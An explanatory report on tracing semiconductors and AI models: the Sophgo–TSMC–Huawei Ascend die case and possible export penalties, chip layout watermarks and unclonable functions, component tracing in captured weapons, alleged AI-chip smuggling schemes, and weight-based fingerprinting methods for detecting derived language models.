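Sophgo said it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation" and had no direct business links with Huawei. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the US tightened its rules in 2020. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. If at least one more company stood between Sophgo and Huawei, all three statements could be literally true.

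There are reasons to take Sophgo's denial seriously. It is a real chip designer that sells AI processors for tasks such as video analysis. It also has ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines whose head reportedly co-founded Sophgo. heise online pointed out that Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes and would be badly hurt by losing access to them, so any involvement with Huawei would be surprising.

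The main argument against the denial comes from the 910B's main die. Its cores belong to Huawei's DaVinci family, and nobody outside Huawei has an obvious use for it. Memory chips are sold widely, so an examiner can learn very little from a Samsung part in a Huawei phone about how it got there. If Sophgo ordered the 910B die, Huawei's design must have reached Sophgo before the order, and the finished dies must then have reached Huawei. An innocent resale would explain how Huawei got the dies, but not how Sophgo got the design.

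This inference holds only if the matching chip was the main die. Some early reports said only that TSMC had made one chip in a multi-chip system. If that chip had been a general-purpose component, Sophgo could have sold it openly without knowing who would use it. The evidence that it was the main die comes from heise online's account of the teardown and the later finding that TSMC made the dies in the 910C.

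US officials were persuaded, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Sophgo was one of 16 Chinese companies that the US blacklisted at the time. The US also listed PowerAir, a Singapore firm, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that it might have helped divert TSMC chips to Huawei. It is not public whether PowerAir was part of the same route as Sophgo or a separate one. A listing is an administrative measure, not a court verdict, so it shows the government's judgement but gives outsiders no new evidence to examine.

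Politicians have spoken with more certainty than the evidence supports. In an August 2026 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a Huawei front company. He wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them. For these claims, his letter cites only a SemiAnalysis article, and the public part of that article describes the arrangement as fact without explaining how its writers know.

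Nobody has published an invoice, shipping document, payment record or witness statement that traces the dies from Sophgo to Huawei. TechInsights judged the packaging to be a Chinese copy, which suggests that the dies went through a packaging plant in China, but no public record shows which plant, who delivered the dies or who paid. Nobody has proved what Sophgo's managers knew either.

### What a front company hides

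The teardown identified the foundry, and the foundry's files identified Sophgo as the customer. If Sophgo was a front, neither could show who it was ordering for, and taking apart more specimens or measuring them more precisely would not help.

Investigators then need to know who controls or pays the firm that placed the order, which can be hard to find out for Chinese companies. In Taipei Times (2024), the Taiwanese researcher Chiang Min-yen said outsiders lack the information to tell which companies are really under Huawei's influence.

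Sophgo may not be the only case. According to the House committee's letter, TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and a 5 nm server processor. A teardown could test part of this by showing whether TSMC made the processor, but TSMC would again have to supply the name on the order.

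### How many dies reached Huawei

The figures in circulation come mostly from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, which yielded 2.9 million dies. They reckoned that this was enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. The sum works if each 910C uses two dies:

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000

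This shows that the estimate is internally consistent, but it could still be wrong. Heim separately told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and that these had probably ended up with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a lower figure of more than two million dies, based on its own sources, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes the account of stockpiling as sound but identifies several inaccuracies in the same report.

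The estimates fall roughly between two and three million. It is unclear how independent they are of one another, and the House committee's figure of $500 million comes from SemiAnalysis. TSMC knows the exact number but has not released it.

Teardowns cannot supply the number either, because they cover so few chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C processors and found TSMC dies in every one. They did not say how many processors were examined, and they still thought SMIC had made a minority of the dies. If SMIC had made one die in ten, five specimens would contain only TSMC dies about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so identical results from a small sample are weak evidence about the rest.

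In September 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies within nine months, while SMIC's output grew. If they were right, an Ascend 910C from 2026 could contain a die from either foundry, and an examiner would have to open it to find out which. Finding another TSMC die would not prove a new breach of the rules, since it might come from the old stock.

### The possible penalty for TSMC

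In April 2025 unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. They based the figure on export control regulations that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The reported penalty is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million of wafers, for which the maximum fine would be $1 billion.

Some writers have since wrongly treated the fine as a fact. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined", and Notebookcheck wrote that it had been. The Reuters report said that the government had taken no public action. In February 2026, Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) described the Applied Materials penalty as the second-highest in BIS history, which rules out an earlier $1 billion penalty against TSMC. TSMC's annual report for 2025, written in 2026, lists a patent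 dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says that the company is still cooperating with the authorities. The House committee's letter of August 2026 still calls the penalty "potential". As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that BIS has charged TSMC or settled with it.

The maximum is also a poor guide to what companies actually pay. The table compares three settled export cases. The Seagate figures come from Claims Journal, the Applied Materials figures from Fenwick, and the Bosch figures from BIS (2026).

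| Company and year of settlement | Goods and recipient | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC | About $126 million | Over $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Micro-electromechanical parts to Huawei | About $72 million | $36 million | About 50% |

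Applying those shares to $500 million of wafers would give TSMC a penalty of about $136 million, $1 billion or $250 million. These figures differ widely because settlements depend on more than the value of the goods, including what the seller knew or should have known. What TSMC knew or should have known is unresolved. The company says in its annual reports that its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of a chip's final use.

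A settlement would probably make more of the Sophgo case public. In its Bosch announcement, BIS gave the dates of the shipments (September 2020 to September 2024) and their value to the dollar. Before it penalises a company, BIS typically sends it a proposed charging letter with the dates and value of the alleged violations. The same details for TSMC would replace the outside estimates of how much it made for Sophgo, but might not show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

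## Identifiers and watermarks in chips, and tracing through sales records

In the Ascend 910B case, investigators relied on traits the die happened to have and on order records that only TSMC could search. Companies can also prepare for tracing in advance. A designer can hide a watermark in a chip's layout to help prove whose design it is, and a manufacturer can give each chip a unique number to help show which sale it came from. These methods only work if someone has kept the secret key for the watermark or a sales ledger for the numbers.

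### Signing a layout

Once engineers have settled what a circuit does, software decides where to place its standard cells and how to run the wires between them. Many of the possible layouts are about equally good, so a designer can choose one that carries a signature. In constraint-based watermarking, the owner turns the signature into extra requirements that the layout must meet, none of which affect what the chip does.

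Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001), in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, illustrate the idea with a logic puzzle that has 556 solutions. They encoded a sentence naming their university as 38 additional conditions, and only two of the 556 solutions met them all. Someone who solved the puzzle without knowing about the signature would land on one of those two by luck with a probability of 2/556, or about 0.36%. (The paper prints 0.00496, apparently a slip.)

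A real layout can hold a much stronger signature. *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design* (Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, 1998) describes one scheme. The owner writes a short message, such as "Placed by QP on 10-10-97", and a one-way function scrambles it into a string of bits. A program uses the bits to pick some of the cells and to decide whether each must sit in an odd or an even row. Ordinary placement software lays out the chip, and a second program then swaps nearby cells until most of the chosen ones are in the right kind of row. To prove ownership, the owner reveals the message, and anyone can then rerun the selection and count how many of the chosen cells are in the right kind of row.

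The proof rests on how unlikely this would be in a layout that somebody made independently. Suppose the signature imposes n requirements, the layout misses m of them, and an unrelated layout would meet any one of them with probability p. The probability that an unrelated layout does at least as well by coincidence is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − p)ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requirements out of n. For odd and even rows, p is one half. In one industrial test layout of about 9,000 cells, the signature covered 56 cells and 52 ended up in the right rows, so m is 4. The sum of C(56, i) for i from 0 to 4 is 396,607, and dividing by 2⁵⁶ gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 180 billion. The mark lengthened the wiring by about 0.3%.

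In forensic statistics, this coincidence probability is a false positive rate. An unaltered copy would certainly show the same 52 matches, so the likelihood ratio in favour of copying is about 180 billion. If the calculation is right, that would outweigh almost any prior doubt that copying occurred.

One reason the formula might be inaccurate is that it treats the requirements as independent of one another. Kahng, Lach and colleagues write that this assumption is often untrue, though they consider it a very good approximation when the signature is small. They add that good layouts of the same circuit tend to resemble each other, which is a reason to choose requirements, such as row parity, that have little to do with quality.

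The formula also assumes that the owner fixed the signature before making the layout. A dishonest claimant could take someone else's layout and try messages until one fit. The 2001 paper calls the result a ghost signature and argues that the search becomes infeasible if courts insist on a low enough probability. One in 180 billion may not be low enough, since a computer can try a very large number of messages.

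If a designer licenses the same marked layout to ten customers, even a perfect watermark match on an illegal copy does not show which customer it came from, because all ten received the same watermark. Qu and Potkonjak (2000), in *Fingerprinting Intellectual Property Using Constraint-Addition*, proposed giving each customer a slightly different version with the same function, so that a leaked copy could be traced to one of them. They call these customer-specific watermarks fingerprints.

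### How well layout marks survive

The 1998 paper tested whether someone could destroy the signature by shuffling cells. On one layout, where 55 of 56 marked cells were in the right rows, the team made random swaps equal in number to 10% of the cells. The probability that the match arose by chance rose only from 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to 53 cells in the right rows, while the wiring grew by 27%. On another layout the wiring grew by 42%. A thief who kept swapping cells would therefore ruin the design well before erasing the mark.

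But the team assumed that the thief did not know how the scheme worked. Kahng and Liu (2026) drop that assumption in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*. They apply Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. They find that the earlier layout marks, including the row scheme that Kahng helped invent, fall short of that standard because an attacker who knows the method can look for the added patterns. They say an attacker could remove one published mark without reducing design quality.

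Marks in other kinds of design problem have done worse. The cryptographers Tri Van Le and Yvo Desmedt broke two early constraint-based schemes. In one, they altered the solution so that a different signature could be read from it, and in the other, they found and removed the mark. They did not attack marks in placement or routing.

Kahng and Liu's replacement spreads the evidence over three stages of layout. A secret key determines the order of selected neighbouring cells, whether selected clock buffers drive an odd or even number of storage elements, and which wires should avoid running against the preferred direction of their layer. A claim succeeds if at least two of the three tests pass. The owner must also register a timestamped commitment to the key before releasing the layout, which rules out searching for a ghost signature afterwards. The table gives the coincidence probabilities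 Kahng and Liu calculated for this scheme and three earlier ones on the same eight test designs.

| Scheme | What carries the mark | Strongest result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row parity | Odd or even rows for chosen cells | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Buffer insertion | Number of signal boosters on chosen wires | 4.9 × 10⁻³² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| *ICMarks* | Chosen cells kept inside one region | 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
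| Kahng and Liu, all stages | Cell order, clock buffers and wiring direction | Below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 6.2 × 10⁻³³ |

Such tiny probabilities depend heavily on the method of calculation. *ICMarks* (2024) itself reports a probability of 7.35 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ for a 50-bit signature, more than eighty orders of magnitude below the best figure Kahng and Liu obtained for the same scheme. The two papers used different test designs and probably different settings, but a gap this large suggests readers should not take the exponent literally.

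Kahng and Liu also ran a more direct check, trying 5,000 wrong keys on each of the eight designs, and none passed. This result is useful, but zero successes in 40,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 13,000, which is far higher than 10⁻³². They set the pass mark for two of the tests at 75% after seeing that wrong keys scored at most 72% and 74%, so each test alone had a narrow margin.

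An attacker who knew the method but not the key had to disturb between 20% and 70% of the eligible cell groups to defeat the cell-order test, and between 20% and 60% of the eligible clock buffer pairs to defeat the clock test. These changes lengthened the wiring on every design. The scheme is weaker on the more advanced of the two manufacturing technologies tested, because its design rules forbid wrong-way wiring. That leaves only two tests, and since both must pass, an attacker needs to defeat only one.

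All of these results come from design files, in which every cell has a name, but a finished chip doesn't carry those names. An examiner with only the chip would first have to photograph the circuit, as Puschner and colleagues did, and then match the cells in the pictures to those in the owner's file. *ICMarks* says that misalignment during reverse engineering might slightly lower the share of the signature that an examiner recovers, but would still leave enough for a confident claim. This seems plausible for row parity, because a photograph of the bottom layer shows which row a cell is in. Reading marks in the wiring would require images of many more layers.

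### What industry adopted

There is little public evidence that chip companies use hidden layout marks, though a company that did would have good reason not to disclose it. Chip companies did adopt an open label. In March 2001, TSMC announced that it had become the first chip manufacturer to track licensed design blocks in the chips it made (TSMC, 2001). The supplier of a block writes an identifying tag into an otherwise unused layer of the layout file, and TSMC's software reads the tag while preparing the masks. TSMC said it would use the tags to report royalties and to warn customers who had included an outdated version of a block.

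Intel requires its outside suppliers and internal design groups to follow a tagging specification based on the same standard. A further effort to tag designs supplied as code, before layout, seems to have stalled, and the Intellectual Property (IP) Tagging Working Group at Accellera, a chip-design standards body, is inactive.

These tags help parties who want to keep accurate records, but someone who has the layout file and wants to hide a block's origin has no reason to leave them in. In an investigation like the one into the 910B, a tag could show that a customer's file contained a particular licensed block, but not who the customer was acting for.

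### Identifying a single chip

A layout watermark is the same in every chip made from the same masks, so it cannot distinguish a processor sold to a university from one sold to a smuggler. To trace a particular sale, the manufacturer needs to tell individual chips apart.

The simplest way to identify a chip is to print a serial number on its package, its circuit board or the server that contains it. An inspector can read the number without tools and compare it with an invoice. It is also the easiest identifier to defeat, because someone can move the label to other hardware.

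A fused code is harder to change than a sticker. During testing, the manufacturer permanently alters a set of tiny fuses in the silicon, which together store a number that software can read. To trace the chip, an inspector needs either a working chip or a laboratory, as well as the manufacturer's list of which numbers went to which customer.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, identifies a chip by random manufacturing differences between its transistors instead of by a stored number. A common design contains many identically designed loops of logic gates, which oscillate at slightly different speeds because of these differences. Comparing the speeds of two loops gives one bit, and comparing many pairs gives a string of bits specific to that chip. The manufacturer records the string before selling the chip. An examiner later measures it again and counts how many bits differ from the record.

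Some bits always change between readings of the same chip, because temperature, voltage and noise affect the loops that produce them. In 2007 Edward Suh and Srinivas Devadas reported a test on 15 programmable chips. Strings from two different chips differed in 46.15% of their bits on average, close to the 50% expected by chance. Repeated readings of the same chip differed in only 0.48%, even when temperature and voltage changed. For a 128-bit string, that is about 59 differing bits between two different chips and fewer than one between two readings of the same chip.

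The examiner therefore has a wide gap in which to set the threshold. If a match means at most ten differing bits, the binomial formula gives a false positive rate of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and the test would wrongly reject a genuine chip about once in 20 billion readings. Like the coincidence probability of a watermark, these rates are extrapolations, because fifteen chips make only 105 pairs, too few to measure such rare events directly. Some of the hundreds of papers on modelling PUFs mathematically deal with predicting a chip's responses without having the chip. This is a serious problem for PUFs that remote services use as passwords, but probably a smaller one for an examiner who holds the chip.

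To find the buyer's name, an investigator still has to follow the chain of sales records that starts from the identifier.

### Trace requests after captured weapons

Investigators have followed such chains most systematically in war zones. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation founded in 2011, sends teams to photograph captured weapons and their components, record the date and place, and interview the forces holding them. It uses photographs from social media only as background, because their origin is hard to verify and they often don't show the external and internal markings needed for a trace. With those markings, CAR can write to the manufacturer and ask who bought the part.

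Euromaidan Press' *How to cut off the oxygen to Russia's war machine* (2022) reports that CAR made four trips to Kyiv in 2022 after the Russian invasion and found that most of the advanced Russian equipment it examined, such as radios and laser range-finders, depended on Western semiconductors. Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers* reports that CAR had by then identified 650 different components from 144 manufacturers. CAR does not name the manufacturers until it has sent them formal trace requests.

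Other teams have published similar counts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, identified 450 Western-made components in Russian systems in August 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Products of over 250 Western companies repeatedly found in Russian weapons* describes a later report by the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, and an international working group on sanctions, which covered almost 2,800 foreign components and named more than 250 manufacturers. Adding these figures together could count some components twice, since the teams may have examined the same types of weapon.

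The totals above also count only parts whose maker somebody could identify. They omit the figures needed to judge how well tracing works, which are the number of requests investigators sent, the share that companies answered and the share of answers that led to a buyer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists non-responses alongside the responses it received to the KSE report, so some companies clearly do not reply.

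The maker's name on a chip is weak evidence of who supplied the chip for a weapon. IPHR and NAKO's *Enabling War Crimes?* (2023), by a human rights group and a Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation, states that it does not accuse the manufacturers of breaking the law or of supplying the Russian military, directly or indirectly, and warns that some components may be counterfeit.

The date on a component can narrow the search. Militarnyi reports that many of the parts CAR examined were made after 2014 and some in 2021, when Russia was already under numerous restrictions. A chip made in 2021 cannot come from a stockpile Russia built up before then, so investigators can ignore earlier sales.

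After that, the trail usually leads into the resale market. A manufacturer can look up the distributor it sold to, and the distributor may know its own customer, but ordinary chips can change hands several times. For The Kyiv Independent's *We tried to buy American chips as a Russian defense manufacturer*, journalists posed as a Russian arms maker and found sellers. The journalists describe dozens of Russian suppliers who obtain American and European chips through intermediaries, including Chinese ones, and resell them to the arms industry. Such firms have little reason to answer questions from a British investigator.

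Each additional sale makes a trace less likely to succeed. If a chip passed through four sellers and each answered 70% of requests, investigators would reach the final buyer about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If one seller refuses, the trace ends, however exact the chip's identifier is.

### Altered labels and the smuggling of AI chips

AI processors should be easier to trace than the cheap parts in a missile because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from few suppliers and often travel inside servers that the maker tracks individually. Recent US prosecutions suggest that smugglers tamper with the labels to evade this tracking, but have less control over payments, orders and camera footage.

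Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 in the U.S. Department of Justice's Operation Gatekeeper. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Exporting these processors to China required a licence.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Gong and Yuan, in the same operation. According to a summary of the charging documents by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), prosecutors allege that the network put the label of a nonexistent brand on the Nvidia chips, described them in the export paperwork as generic computer parts and misstated their destination. Yuan allegedly also helped to organise sham inspections. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* gives the brand as "SANDKYAN". A customs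 officer who read only the box and the declaration would have found no link to Nvidia.

Relabelling the chips could not change the records of their purchase. According to court documents reported by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the processors. The order covered 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips, eight per board, at about $23,000 a chip. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide the order into three transactions.

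These records support each other. The bank transfer shows a payer, a date and an amount, and the deposit two days later matches that amount and links it to a list of specific products. Lenovo kept its records for ordinary business reasons. Together, the records connect a third party's money to an order for controlled chips. Nobody has published such a link for Sophgo and Huawei.

The Wire China then looked into the payer, Fortune Global, and found regulatory filings in which one of its suppliers described it as a subsidiary of a company called Shengda. Shengda did not respond to questions, and Fortune Global's website disappeared after the reporters got in touch. The supplier's filings are useful because they come from outside the suspected chain, but they could be wrong or out of date, and they do not show what Fortune Global or Shengda knew about Hsu's exports.

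Labels were more central to a case that prosecutors brought in March 2026 against people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker. According to Gizmodo's summary of the indictment, the servers went first to a company in Southeast Asia, which had them repackaged and sent on to China in unmarked boxes. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly filled the warehouse where the servers were supposed to be with thousands of replicas, then moved labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

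If that is true, the serial numbers on the shelves would have matched the sales records while the real servers were in China. Prosecutors say the dummies deceived both Supermicro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates one relabelling session to shortly before a Commerce Department check in December 2025. The replicas did not work, according to the indictment, so an inspector who had switched one on and tried to read the code stored in its processors would have got no response.

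The indictment describes warehouse surveillance footage of people removing the stickers and attaching them to the dummies. Such footage is stronger evidence of intent than a false serial number, which could in principle be a mistake. But investigators have it only if a camera was in the right place and nobody deleted the recording.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that about two weeks later the Justice Department announced another indictment, accusing two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia processors to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks on buyers and "did not receive GPUs from us". If so, Nvidia's screening worked before there was any chip to trace. But Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own sales. Buyers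 can also get its processors through server makers and resellers.

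## Comparing the weights of two models

A developer who builds on somebody else's model has to keep most of its weights, because the product depends on them. An examiner who can read the weights of both models can therefore compare them directly to test whether one was derived from the other. In its published test, the best of these methods separated derived models from unrelated ones without error, but the test included only twenty unrelated models.

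### Why weights keep a trace

Training from scratch begins with random weights. A large network can predict text about equally well with an enormous number of different sets of weights, and the random start largely decides which set training reaches. Two teams that use the same architecture, or even the same data, therefore end up with unrelated weights. Further training of an existing model starts from its finished weights and usually changes them only slightly.

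*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports how similar models' weights are using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated lists. The 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 scored about 0.99 against Meta's chat version of it and 0.089 against OpenLLaMA, which another team trained from scratch with the same architecture.

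This simple comparison fails easily, because a model's internal units can be reordered without changing its behaviour. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the units in derived versions of four public models, the cosine lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

The calculation is also easy to get wrong. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a cosine similarity of 0.025 between Llama 2 and WizardMath, a version of Llama 2 trained further on mathematics. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.9965 for what appears to be the same pair. The results probably differ because the two teams lined up the matrices differently. An examiner who relied on the first figure would have wrongly concluded that WizardMath was not derived from Llama 2.

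### How AWM works

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for Accurate Weight-Matrix fingerprint, presents a comparison that gives the same answer however someone has rearranged the weights. It was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

AWM compares only the models' embeddings, query matrices and key matrices, because changes to these are especially likely to spoil a model's behaviour. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Each column of this table is one dimension of the model's internal representation of text. In every layer, a query matrix and a key matrix help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes each new one.

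Two copies of the same model can look different in these parts. One may have its dimensions reordered, some signs reversed, all its numbers rescaled, or its query and key matrices rotated in a way that cancels out. AWM corrects for the first two differences in one step and the other two in the next.

The software first aligns the two models' embedding tables. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain (about 100 are enough), it computes the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, then finds the one-to-one pairing of columns with the highest total similarity, ignoring sign. If two paired columns have a negative similarity, the software reverses the sign of one. The dimensions of the two models are then in the same order and have matching signs.

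The procedure returns a best pairing even for unrelated models. This should not inflate the final score much, because AWM fits the pairing on the embeddings and computes the score from other weights.

The second step compares the attention matrices layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be the aligned query matrix from one model, with a row for each dimension, and let Y be the corresponding matrix from the other. The software forms two square tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K shows how similarly the query matrix treats two of the dimensions. The score is

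CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the two tables vary together. In the simplest version, one subtracts the row and column averages from each table, multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is then the cosine similarity between the two centred tables (*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, 2026).

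Rotating X means multiplying it by a matrix U for which UUᵀ is the identity, and this leaves K unchanged:

(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Multiplying X by a constant c multiplies K by c², which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Reordering the rows of X changes K, so the alignment has to come first.

The simplest version of HSIC has a bias that makes unrelated matrices look somewhat alike. AWM avoids this by setting the diagonals of K and L to zero and using

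HSIC(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2S(KL) / (m − 2)] / (m(m − 3))

where m is the number of rows, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S is the sum of all entries. The correction matters a great deal. With it, the fine-tuned models in Zeng and colleagues' test scored on average about 356 standard deviations above the unrelated pairs. Without it, they scored about 18 above.

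AWM's final score is the average absolute value of the CKA scores for the query and key matrices across all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, the software first pairs the layers using the same matching procedure. A comparison takes about 30 seconds on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. When Zeng and colleagues reordered, rescaled, rotated or changed the signs of the weights of five well-known models, AWM scored every altered copy as 100% similar to its original.

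### Results on 150 pairs

Zeng and colleagues then tested AWM on 60 pairs, each made up of a base model and a model derived from it, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of change. The changes were fine-tuning on examples, continued pretraining (on up to 5.5 trillion tokens), reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning, and upcycling, which reuses a model's weights to build a larger one that uses only some of its parts at a time. For the unrelated pairs, they took ten separately trained models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion, and compared every two models of the same size, for a total of 90 pairs.

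AWM made no errors. The unrelated pairs were at most 1.5% similar and averaged below 0.5%. The table shows how many derived pairs each method detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Kind of change | AWM | HuRef | Attention variance | Plain cosine | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
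| Upcycling | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Images or sound | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Pruning | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 100% | 87% | 75% | 43% | 30% |

HuRef, an earlier weight test, also allows for reordering. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), it combines a model's matrices into terms that stay the same when someone rearranges the weights. Unlike AWM, HuRef does not tolerate long further training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the similarity of such terms to Llama 2's was 0.995 for a model trained further on 5 million tokens, 0.50 after 13 billion and 0.23 after 700 billion.

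The attention-variance method is much simpler. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) take four attention matrices from each layer and compute the standard deviation of each matrix's entries. This gives four sequences with one value per layer, which they correlate with the same sequences from another model. The method became known when they used it to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

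The method reduces billions of weights to a few hundred numbers, so unrelated models can easily resemble each other. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. These resemblances make it hard to choose a threshold. The method missed a quarter of the derived pairs in Zeng and colleagues' test.

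AWM separated derived pairs from unrelated ones perfectly, but by a narrow margin. Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each derived pair lies above the average for unrelated pairs. An identical copy, with a similarity of 100%, lies about 355 above, so one standard deviation is about 0.28 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that Meta derived from one with 8 billion weights, lies only 12 above, which works out to a similarity of about 3.8%. The highest-scoring unrelated pair reached 1.5%. A threshold that separates all the derived pairs from the unrelated ones must therefore fall between 1.5% and 3.8%, although most derived pairs scored above 80%.

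### Comparing activations instead of weights

REEF compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while processing text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave both models the same 200 questions, recorded their activations at one layer and compared them with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each row of the recorded activations represents a question instead of a dimension, so the order of the dimensions doesn't affect the result and the method needs no alignment step.

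In the researchers' own test, the average similarity to Llama 2's activations at the 18th layer was 0.997 for models derived from it and 0.222 for unrelated models. The similarity was still 0.996 for a derived model trained on a further 700 billion tokens. But most of these results came from comparisons with a single base model.

The results were very different when Zeng and colleagues compared the unrelated models with one another. REEF's scores averaged 42% for the 7-billion-weight models and 47% for the larger ones, but many unrelated pairs scored above 80%, and some above 95%. The scores were so spread out that 100% was less than two standard deviations above the average for unrelated models. An examiner who treated 80% as proof of copying would have accused several developers who had trained their own models.

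This is probably because activations reflect what a model has learned, and different models learn many of the same things. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found CKA scores above 0.5 for many pairs of separately trained language models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models' late activations point towards when they answer 250 factual questions. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary brought these scores to 0.35 and 0.33, but the test still could not distinguish shared data from shared weights.

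Other teams have had better results with REEF. Researchers often summarise how well a method works by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. REEF's AUC was 0.78 in Zeng and colleagues' test, 0.95 to 0.97 in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) and 0.987 in the test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

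Much of this difference comes from the choice of models. All the related models in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' test derived from Llama 2, whereas Zeng and colleagues used many base models. They also included upcycled models and models extended to images or sound, and REEF caught none of these. *Beyond QA Matching* also tested whether REEF could identify the parent from a list of candidates. REEF ranked the right one first for 15 of 22 suspects and among the top three for 21. REEF can therefore help suggest a parent, but ranking candidates is easier than showing that a suspect has a parent at all.

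### What zero errors in 90 pairs is worth

Zero false matches in 90 pairs is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.3% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/90)). This assumes the pairs are independent, but AWM's are not, since they reuse 20 models, each of which appears in nine pairs. One model with an unusual trait that made it resemble others could affect nine results at once, and if none of the 20 had such a trait, none of the 90 pairs would reveal the problem.

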